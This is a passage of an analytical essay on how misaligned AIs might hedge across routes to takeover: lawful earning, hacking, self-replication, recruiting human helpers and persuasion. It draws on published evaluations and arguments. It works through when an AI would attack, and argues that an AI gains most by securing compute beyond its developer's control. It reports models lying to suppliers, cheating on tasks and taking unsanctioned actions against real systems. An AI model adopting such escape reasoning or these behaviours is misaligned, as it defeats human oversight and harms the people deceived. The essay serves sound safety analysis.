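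Critics also asked why AIs would go on respecting human property once people were too weak to defend it. Barnett answered that AIs would need stable laws to make long-term plans. He added that they would themselves become obsolete as newer models appeared, so they would not want a custom of robbing the obsolete. He compared humans in such a world to retired people, whose savings are safe even though they could not physically defend them. One critic, Marcel D, replied that a rational AI would know that its own theft would hardly affect the custom. Barnett said laws would deal with individual thieves, while robbing humanity as a whole would need a collective decision. Another critic pointed to the way people treat farm animals, and Barnett replied that animals cannot make contracts or share a legal system with us. His comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks, because retired people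 can also vote and many have working relatives who would object.

An AI can choose lawful trade only if the law lets it keep what it earns. Grace thinks it quite plausible that human owners will keep what their AIs earn, which would leave a misaligned AI with little to gain from honest work. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people.

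### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, replied to Barnett in the same comments that people should not fear only violent or unlawful takeovers. He gave two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AIs invent an ideology as contagious as communism and Christianity combined, and its human followers willingly starve so that the robot economy can grow. In the other, AIs bribe politicians to legalise the heat pollution from robot factories. The factories then copy themselves across the ocean floor and boil the oceans, killing nearly everyone.

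Barnett replied that it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in imagined futures, and that realistic cases would be less clear-cut than Kokotajlo's. He preferred to specify the kind of takeover that worried him most. He also thought his argument already covered boiling the oceans, which he considered violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo told him to replace the bribes with legal lobbying, and added that we do not call coal companies violent even though their pollution melts ice caps and causes floods.

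Kokotajlo's position is stronger in this exchange, because Barnett had already conceded that his argument did not address people peacefully handing control to AIs over time. This matters for hedging because an AI that trades, lobbies and persuades within the law commits no crime for investigators to discover, and it can keep its gains even if a secret plan never becomes worthwhile. Barnett's argument is a reason to expect fewer secret plots, but it doesn't settle how much power AIs could gain in public.

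### AIs that let opportunities pass

Barnett and Kokotajlo both picture an AI that compares its options and takes the best one. Grace questions whether AI systems will be that consistent. In theory, a perfectly consistent agent, which she calls a utility maximiser, would take any opportunity that served its goal well enough, but no physical system can do all the necessary calculations. She calls real systems pseudo-agents, which push towards an outcome in many situations but don't take every chance to bring it about.

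Her example is an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and plans strategy, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way. Such an AI might still commit fraud if an opportunity resembled its usual work. To hedge, though, it would have to look for unfamiliar routes to power and keep pursuing them when its ordinary work gave it no reason to.

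Grace presents this as a gap in the usual argument for AI risk that someone may be able to fill. She also admits that humans are pseudo-agents and are consistent enough to be alarming. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to a bundle of reflexes than a maximiser. That guess now looks wrong as a description of what AI can do. As proof that AI can carry out long plans, Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning that took 125 pages to summarise. But people gave the model that problem, so its persistence does not show that an AI would pursue power as persistently without being asked.

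### Why the four arguments have to be answered separately

An AI far beyond human ability might be an exception to all four arguments if it left no readable traces and never failed. For a less capable AI, rebutting one argument does not rebut the others, and the sceptics rely on different ones. Grace argues that power is hard to gain and barely mentions detection. Barnett relies on exposure and on learning from failures, and his argument would hold even if every step were easy.

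Suppose that copies of an AI are defrauding a bank, recruiting followers and breaking into a cloud company. Even if they leave no traces, they may fail together because they all misjudge how the cloud company checks its customers. Replacing two of the copies with unrelated systems removes that shared weakness, but then the AI has to trust two outsiders that could report it. Even if the bank learns nothing from a failed fraud, the next one needs an account, a false identity and someone to collect the money. These may all be easy to get, but a single suspicious payment can still lead the police to the person who collects it.

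## The view that hedging matters only to an AI that could fail

An AI that was certain to win could ignore the risk of leaving traces. As Joseph Carlsmith reconstructs it in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic argument for AI risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, comes close to assuming such an AI. It assumes that some AIs could take over easily, with almost no risk of failure and "via a very wide variety of methods". He agrees that this would be extremely scary if true. If it isn't true, the AI has a much harder decision to make.

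An AI that could easily take power would have many routes to it but little reason to hedge. If its best plan has a 99% chance of success, backup plans can raise its overall chance by at most one percentage point.

Carlsmith uses an example from Bostrom to show how much the argument depends on easy takeover. An AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip makes one, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make some spares. This is sensible only if takeover requires almost no effort and carries almost no risk. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made a paperclip, takeover can make it at most 0.1 percentage points surer, so even a 1% risk that people will shut it down and destroy the paperclip makes the attempt a bad idea.

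### What an AI that could fail has to weigh

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI to an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system to steal about $10 million. She believes she has an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on five things:

- **Satisfaction without the theft:** how much she likes her job and her salary. For an AI, this is the value of its best option that doesn't involve takeover.
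- **Ambition:** how much she wants $10 million, given that she would have to live abroad under a false name.
- **Inhibition:** how much she dislikes lying and stealing.
- **Chance of success:** 50%, by her own estimate.
- **Aversion to failure:** how much she fears the ways it could go wrong. Failing to get into the system might not matter much, but prison would.

An AI's ambition depends on the kind of takeover it could achieve. If it could win only through a nuclear war, it would gain a wasteland, and if it needed help from AIs with other goals, it would have to share what it won.

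Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on these factors, apart from the even chance of success, but the earlier example based on Shulman's rule shows how hedging can affect an AI's decision. If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and its best peaceful option at 60, it attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. It therefore stays peaceful if it has a single plan with a 50% chance, but attacks if adding more routes raises the chance to 65%.

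The same 15 percentage points would not change the decision of an AI that started at 20%, because 35% is still too low. An AI that started at 70% would attack anyway, and hedging would make it more likely to win. So hedging changes the decision only for an AI slightly below its threshold.

The other factors move the threshold. If the AI values failure at −50 instead of 0, it needs about a 73% chance of success. If it dislikes the steps required, so that success is worth only 90, it needs about 67%. Either change would keep an AI with a 65% chance of success peaceful. But if people were planning to replace the AI, and this cut the value of peace from 60 to 30, even its single plan with a 50% chance of success would be worth trying.

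How far ahead the AI looks also matters. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares what an AI would lose by confronting humans with the risk that they shut it down. In its examples, an AI that cares little about the future has no reason to confront anyone, even when the risk of shutdown is considerable, because it would give up rewards now for later benefits it barely values.

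### Paying an AI to stay peaceful

People could try to keep an AI below its threshold by making peace worth more to it. Barnett would do this through lawful trade. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering deals to misaligned AIs that are unlikely to be able to take over. For this to work, the AI has to trust the people making the offer and want something they can provide without giving up much.

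A deal would cost less if the AI disliked gambling. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. A misaligned AI with this preference would tend to choose a modest but likely payment over a rebellion that was unlikely to succeed.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train models to have a precise form of risk aversion that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. Using a formula from earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, they aimed for an AI that values x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. To this AI, an even chance of $100 is worth about $38. If it can have $500 for certain, it will refuse to risk that money on a larger prize, however large, unless its chance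 of winning is above about 99.3%, so hedging that raised its chance from 50% to 65% would not change its decision.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote a description of this character and trained four language models to behave as if they had been given it. The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as well as models that were given the description. The two Qwen models improved much less on the same questions, although the best version of each did very well when the questions took a different form. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution. All the questions were about imaginary bets, so the results don't show what a model would do with a real chance to escape.

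One reader of Carlsmith's framework expected that an AI steered towards peaceful options would choose plans that seemed benign but also tilted "the playing field further in the AI's favor". This is a serious problem for the numerical example, which treats peace and takeover as separate choices, because an AI that accepted a salary could spend it on a second route to power. Carlsmith also notes that a takeover might begin with AIs that want only somewhat more freedom or resources.

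### Finding a route that the AI is willing to take

Having many routes can also help an AI that is unwilling to do certain things. Suppose its makers have trained it never to lie or kill. With enough routes to choose from, it may find one that involves neither, or at least nothing it counts as lying or killing. For example, it might mislead people with true statements, or design another AI that has no objection to killing.

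Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem. If an AI's makers penalise its top-ranked plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover.

If each route has a 90% chance of requiring something the AI refuses to do, an AI with 50 independent routes has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one it can accept. With three routes, the chance is 27%. Carlsmith therefore thinks it would be much easier to restrain an AI that could take over only in a few specific ways, such as by hacking data centres or lying to people. Training that punished obvious bad behaviour might be enough, even if it shaped the AI's motives imprecisely.

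In this case the AI needs a long list of possible routes but may follow only one, so it isn't hedging. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. Nearly every secret plan involves deceiving someone, so a reliable refusal to deceive would rule out most of these plans at once. It would not rule out the open lobbying and persuasion that worried Kokotajlo.

An AI might also object to seeking power as such. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an AI with this aversion might not seek power even when doing so would best serve its goals. But its makers couldn't make the aversion too broad, because an AI that runs a company has to compete for customers and money.

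### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try because people cannot learn from a failure that kills them. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith takes "the first critical try" to mean the first time that AIs have a decisive strategic advantage.

He adds that people could still learn from smaller failures beforehand, including failed takeovers. People have sometimes succeeded at difficult things, such as landing on the moon, on the first attempt by practising where mistakes did less harm. Yudkowsky worries that this won't work for AI, perhaps because a misaligned AI would behave well in every test until it was strong enough to win.

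There may be no exact moment when the first critical try begins. Carlsmith expects there could be a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. Hedging could then make an attack come sooner. If one model's best plan had a 50% chance of success and its successor's had a 70% chance, the first model might attack only if hedging raised its chance above the threshold at which it would act.

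He distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage, according to how many AIs are involved and whether they work together.

| Who has the advantage | What it takes for them to win | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs that can coordinate | All of them agree to try | Stop them coordinating, and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
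| Several AIs acting separately over a short period | All of them seek power at about the same time | Very difficult, because cutting off their communications is not enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long period | All of them seek power, perhaps months apart | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks we may well be able to prevent any one AI from gaining the advantage alone. But the best protection against a very capable AI may be other capable AIs that guard computer systems and watch for bad behaviour. If those AIs joined the one they were watching, or merely stopped working for humans, people could still lose control.

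The boundary between one AI and several is unclear. In his essay on first critical tries, Carlsmith counted copies with the same origin and goals as one AI. In 2025, he suggested it might be simpler to count every copy separately, because people can interrupt messages between copies and each copy might want power only for itself. So a hundred copies of one model could belong in the first or second row of the table, depending on the definition.

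### Many routes without a planner

The last two rows of the table cover cases with many routes to power that nobody has planned as a set. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping and starting to copy itself in one country, while another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. The two might even be rivals. People have to deal with both, even though neither AI is hedging.

The outcome depends largely on how quickly people can respond. Suppose ten AIs escape each year at random times. On average, about 0.2 are loose at any moment if people take a week to contain each one, and five if they take six months.

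The escapes may happen together rather than at random, because war or a natural disaster could give many AIs a better chance at the same moment, and one AI's attempt could encourage others. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compares this to a revolt or coup. He pictures a world in which AIs run factories and data centres and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. Each AI behaves well as long as it expects the rest to stop it, but if the AIs come to expect each other to join in, they may all turn on humans at once.

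This gives a misaligned AI another way to cross the 60% threshold. It might have a 10% chance of success alone and a 65% chance if other AIs attacked too. It wouldn't need to add routes of its own, because the others would provide them.

Investigators would also find it harder to use one of these AIs to find another, because two AIs that have never communicated share no messages, bank accounts or accomplices. Similar training might give them the same faults, which would help investigators, but experiments are needed to show how far this holds across systems.

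### When there is no secret to discover

One reader of Carlsmith's essay on first critical tries thought it began too late in the story. The reader thought people would most likely lose control because competition favours AIs they don't meaningfully control, and that no AI would gain a decisive advantage until later.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops a theory of such slow disasters in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligence with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

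Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

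Many different AI systems contribute to the disaster, and each one harms only part of society until the harms begin to reinforce one another. This is a collapse rather than a takeover, because no AI has to want power or hold any at the end.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

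In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of control that doesn't require a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse orders.

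If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human decisions will lose business to those that don't. Governments will get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments to states that live on oil money and can neglect their citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* singles out a similar point about culture, which has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive.

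Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for weaker rules and influence public opinion. If governments tried to remedy this by taxing AI profits and giving the money to citizens, citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government depended less on them.

A hedging AI would also seek money, followers and political influence, and use each to gain more of the others. But in this account nobody has to intend the result, because each company or government hands over a little more work to AI for ordinary reasons.

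This makes the argument from detection much weaker. An auditor who caught an AI stealing from a bank would have uncovered a crime, but letting an AI approve loans is a business decision that the bank may already have disclosed in its annual report. Discovering it would not lead the auditor to an accomplice or a wider plot.

People would need to measure the change instead. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. People might still not act on these figures, because a company or country that held back alone could fall behind its competitors.

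Human influence might also fade before AIs work independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AIs. Cheaper work from these teams may win even if it reflects human values less well.

The sociological objection is that people resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for including forces that increase the danger and leaving out those that would reduce it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and to Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

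Jedlička is right that people probably wouldn't accept such a decline quietly. It is less certain that they could stop it, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Resistance would therefore have a better chance while armies and police still relied on people.

A misaligned AI could benefit from this process without having caused it. In the earlier example, attacking with a 65% chance of success was worth 65 to the AI. Suppose waiting ten years, while people handed over more control, would raise that chance to 90%. If the AI had an 80% chance of lasting that long, waiting would be worth 72, so it would do better to stay peaceful for now. With only a 50% chance of lasting, waiting would be worth 45, and the AI would do better to attack. Companies often replace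 their models within a year, so waiting would make sense only if the AI expected its successors to share its goals.

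## Money, computing power and hacking: are the routes open and separate?

Hedging requires routes that are open and separate. By late 2026, AI systems had done well in tests of several skills a takeover would require, most clearly hacking. But the testers usually supplied things a rogue AI would have to get for itself, such as a computer to run on, some starting money and hours of uninterrupted time.

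### Earning money

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discounts when staff talked it into them, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

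Newer Claude models did better in a second phase later that year. They had better tools for tracking costs and stock, and the shop mostly made a profit, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. In the first version, even models with high average earnings sometimes misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that, in the second version, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. Andon Labs had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay.

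So AI can run a small business, and its long-term reliability has improved. But people owned the shop and its bank account, and the simulation had no bank that might check the account holder's identity. An AI working for itself would first have to get an account. If it found a person to hold one, that person could report it or keep the money.

### Breaking into computer systems

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. The hardest test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes an attack on the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak spot planted for the models to find, and its security was stronger.

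OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs on a network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April.

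The models received a goal and no plan. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier test networks. This matters for hedging because an AI that can work out a new attack is less likely to run out of options when a familiar one fails. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability includes the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both models.

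A perfect score still leaves some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would win 12 runs out of 12 about one time in 20. All the runs also took place on the same network, so they measure how reliably the models can beat Zero Energy rather than what share of companies they could beat.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with cyberattacks, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. It is more informative about a misaligned AI, because training a model to refuse people's requests might not stop it from pursuing a goal of its own, and filters on OpenAI's servers could not affect a copy running elsewhere. But an AI still on those servers would have to get past the filters, and the test does not show whether it could.

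Zero Energy also had no people or AI responding to intruders, only automated protection on its machines, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models therefore showed that they could find a way through, but not that they could do it unnoticed or keep control afterwards. A real security team would have had most of a day to notice the intrusion in a median run.

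*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the model an average score of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. The model's ability to break into networks seems to have improved faster than its ability to stay hidden. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

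An error in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work their way towards. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, they had no login details but began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore better evidence that they can spread through a network than that they can enter one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. A foothold is a realistic starting point for an AI that a company already uses as an agent on its own network.

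Some of the other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network was small, one Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which made the test harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more time or better supporting software might improve them.

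Models have also reached real systems. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) says that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that same summer, mostly by basic means. AISI's agents were trying to solve the challenge, so the incident is evidence of what models can do and how far they will go to finish a task, not that they want power. It also shows that watching the network is useful, because AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

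Defenders can use AI too, but Martin quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. A defender's mistake can shut down a hospital's computers, while an attacker may lose very little if an experiment fails.

### Running outside a developer's control

A hacked network is of limited use to an AI that its developer can turn off. To get beyond the developer's reach, the AI would need a copy of its weights and a computer powerful enough to run them. In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents obtain their own resources and avoid shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to large numbers of such agents. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in one kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which they could spend on computers. That estimate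 assumes the agents could compete with existing criminals, who can also use AI.

AISI's 2025 RepliBench divides self-replication into four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new computers and keeping the copies running. Given ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least once on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 task families. Models at the time struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up lasting copies.

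Ten tries is a lot for an AI that needs to stay hidden. If the tries are independent, a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten has only about a 7% chance on each. Failures have no consequences in a laboratory, but outside one, each could leave a failed login or a rejected application for someone to investigate.

RepliBench tested these skills separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined hacking and copying in one task. The Palisade Research team told a model to break into a server, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

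The success rate rose from 6% of runs for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Chinese model, Qwen3.5. Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs.

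In a longer test, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to a Qwen model running on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy then copied itself to one in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness and no layers of defence. The researchers had also fitted each with a graphics processor powerful enough to run the copy, and most hacked websites sit on machines without one. The strongest models are also much harder to steal than Qwen, which anyone can download.

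Whether copies would spread depends on how quickly people remove them. Suppose a copy has a 33% chance of succeeding at each suitable machine it attacks. If it can attack two before someone shuts it down, it makes 0.67 new copies on average, and the population shrinks. If it can attack six, it makes two on average, and the population doubles with each generation. A small change in the defenders' speed, or in the number of unprotected machines with good graphics processors, could therefore make a large difference. Air and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI still treats self-replication as an ability that triggers stronger safeguards or delays a release.

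An AI might not need to leave its developer's machines. It could run unauthorised copies there, which METR calls a rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that ordinary training could give it a motive, since training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks.

### Acting in the physical world

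Software alone does not give an AI factories, weapons or a way to repair its own computers. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They found that each method would be extremely difficult, but they could not rule any of them out. People are numerous, widely spread and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors.

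They concluded that an AI would need four things whichever method it used:

- It would have to have extinction as a goal.
- It would have to control important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to finish.
- It would have to survive without people to maintain it.

An AI could take over without killing everyone, so it might need less than this. It could leave power stations and chip factories in human hands for years, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. But it would still need some control over physical systems, and until it had robots it would need people to help it. The last three items on RAND's list are the same for very different weapons, so an AI that failed to get human help could not solve the problem by switching from nuclear weapons to disease.

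### What the routes have in common

The same is true of routes to power in general. The table lists what each route would need, judging from the tests and how banks, cloud companies and suppliers normally work.

| Route | Computing power | Accounts and identity | Payment | Time unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money lawfully | Yes, for as long as it trades | Yes, to receive and hold money | Some, for stock or advertising | Little, if the owner allows the work |
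| Breaking into computer systems | Yes, for hours or days | Not always | Little | Yes |
| Running copies elsewhere | Yes, on powerful chips | Yes, if it rents machines | Yes, if it rents machines | Yes, for as long as they run |
| Winning followers | Yes | Yes, on the platforms people use | Helpful | Only if it hides its aims |
| Acting in the physical world | Yes | Yes, to order goods and hire people | Yes | Yes, if the project is harmful |
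| Secretly using its developer's machines | Yes, but the developer pays | It may already have them | No | Yes |

All six routes require computing power. While the AI runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can end all of them by turning it off. The routes are therefore separate only if the developer doesn't find out what the AI is doing, or leaves it running anyway.

Suppose an AI has four routes to power, each with a 30% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. Now suppose all four require the AI to find a place to run outside its developer's control, which it has a 40% chance of doing. If it finds one, each route has a 75% chance of success, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, because 40% of 75% is 30%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 40%, and adding more routes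 with the same requirement cannot raise it above 40%.

A second place to run would help much more. If the AI had two independent 40% chances of finding a place to run, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and its chance of success would rise to about 64% as well. An AI in this position should therefore look for somewhere else to run before it starts a fifth scheme. Defenders also have reason to concentrate on what the schemes share. If the AI has only one chance of finding a place to run, cutting that chance from 40% to 20% would halve its chance of success, whereas blocking one of the four routes completely would lower its chance of success by less than a percentage point.

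The needs also depend on one another. An AI can rent computers with money, but it must already be running somewhere to earn any. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. The simulated vending business made a profit of about $21 a day, enough to run a model that expensive for less than two hours. The comparison is rough, since the two tests used different models and the price of a run includes OpenAI's profit margin. A smaller model or a better business would narrow the gap, but an AI supporting itself honestly would still need a much better source of income than a vending machine.

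An AI that stole computing power would not have to pay for it and might not need an account. Time unobserved would matter more, because the machine's owner might notice that an expensive chip was busy. Copying the model could also attract attention. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested has 122 billion parameters, which take up 122 gigabytes at one byte each. An unusual data transfer alerted AISI's security team in July.

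Some routes are more separate than others. A secret project on the developer's machines and a rented computer in another country would usually fail for different reasons. The developer's engineers might find the first, while the second might end because of an unpaid bill. Lawful earning and open persuasion need little secrecy, so better monitoring would not stop them, although the developer could still withdraw the AI. Physical projects are the least separate because they need nearly everything in the table, as well as human helpers. This makes them a poor backup if the other routes fail.

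An AI that had already spread to many machines would not depend on any one of them. In the test that ran from Canada to India, each copy had its own weights and could work without the others. Air and colleagues point out that people would have to disable every copy. By 2026, then, AI could copy itself to other computers if they were undefended and had suitable chips. Nobody has shown that the strongest models could copy their own weights this way while their developers were watching.

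## Winning human allies and devoted followers

Until an AI has robots, it needs people for physical tasks, such as installing a server or collecting a parcel. It also needs them for things only people and their companies can legally do, such as opening a bank account, signing a lease or suing over a broken contract. Some people have access that an AI lacks, because they work for its developer or hold the password to a network. People can also protect an AI by hiding it or by objecting to proposals to switch it off.

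*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could win human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and could also give them valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger because any property would officially belong to a human. He does not estimate how many people would agree to help, or how many of them would tell others.

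### Four kinds of helper

Some helpers would work for pay without knowing they were serving an AI, such as a courier who delivers a graphics processor to a warehouse. Such people are easy to replace, and each can reveal only one small task. But they will do only work that looks ordinary, and every job leaves a record of a payment and an address. They may also become curious, or sue if they aren't paid.

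An AI could also threaten or deceive people. If it found embarrassing messages on a bank employee's phone, it might force the employee to approve a transfer that no bribe would have bought. But the employee would want the threat to end, and could go to the police. Deception gives victims no reason to complain until they discover it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, some of Sable's recruits believe it is their boyfriend, and any of them could start to doubt this after asking to meet.

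Partners know roughly what they are dealing with and help because they expect to gain. For example, a company might let an AI use its servers without supervision in return for profitable trading strategies. This would give the AI legal standing and money, and also some protection, since exposure would hurt the company too. Partnerships tend to come to light through audits and quarrels over money, or when prosecutors offer one side a better deal. Partners also have to trust that the AI will keep its promises once it no longer needs their help.

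Believers help because they think the AI deserves it. They may work without pay, take risks that a hired helper would refuse, and carry on when the AI has nothing to offer them. But people who believe in a cause usually want others to believe in it too, so they are likely to advertise their loyalty even if they can keep a particular task secret.

### How well AI persuades

To win partners or believers, an AI has to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. These included almost 19,000 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

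The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much.

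The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants mostly could not tell which were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about 50 words a message and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as a human friend would have to write at a similar pace. It might then be only as persuasive as a champion debater, but it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

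When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that needed someone to pay for its servers every month would therefore have to keep persuading that person.

Persuasion may also work better for weakening opinions than for creating loyalty. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found in an experiment that people became less confident in their political beliefs after a chatbot argued against them, an effect that lasted up to 21 days. Their confidence did not rise when the chatbot tried to strengthen their views. So an AI might find it easier to make people doubt a safety rule than to win their devotion to a cause.

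### Open and hidden influence

These experiments all put people in a conversation about the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, let registered voters in three US states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

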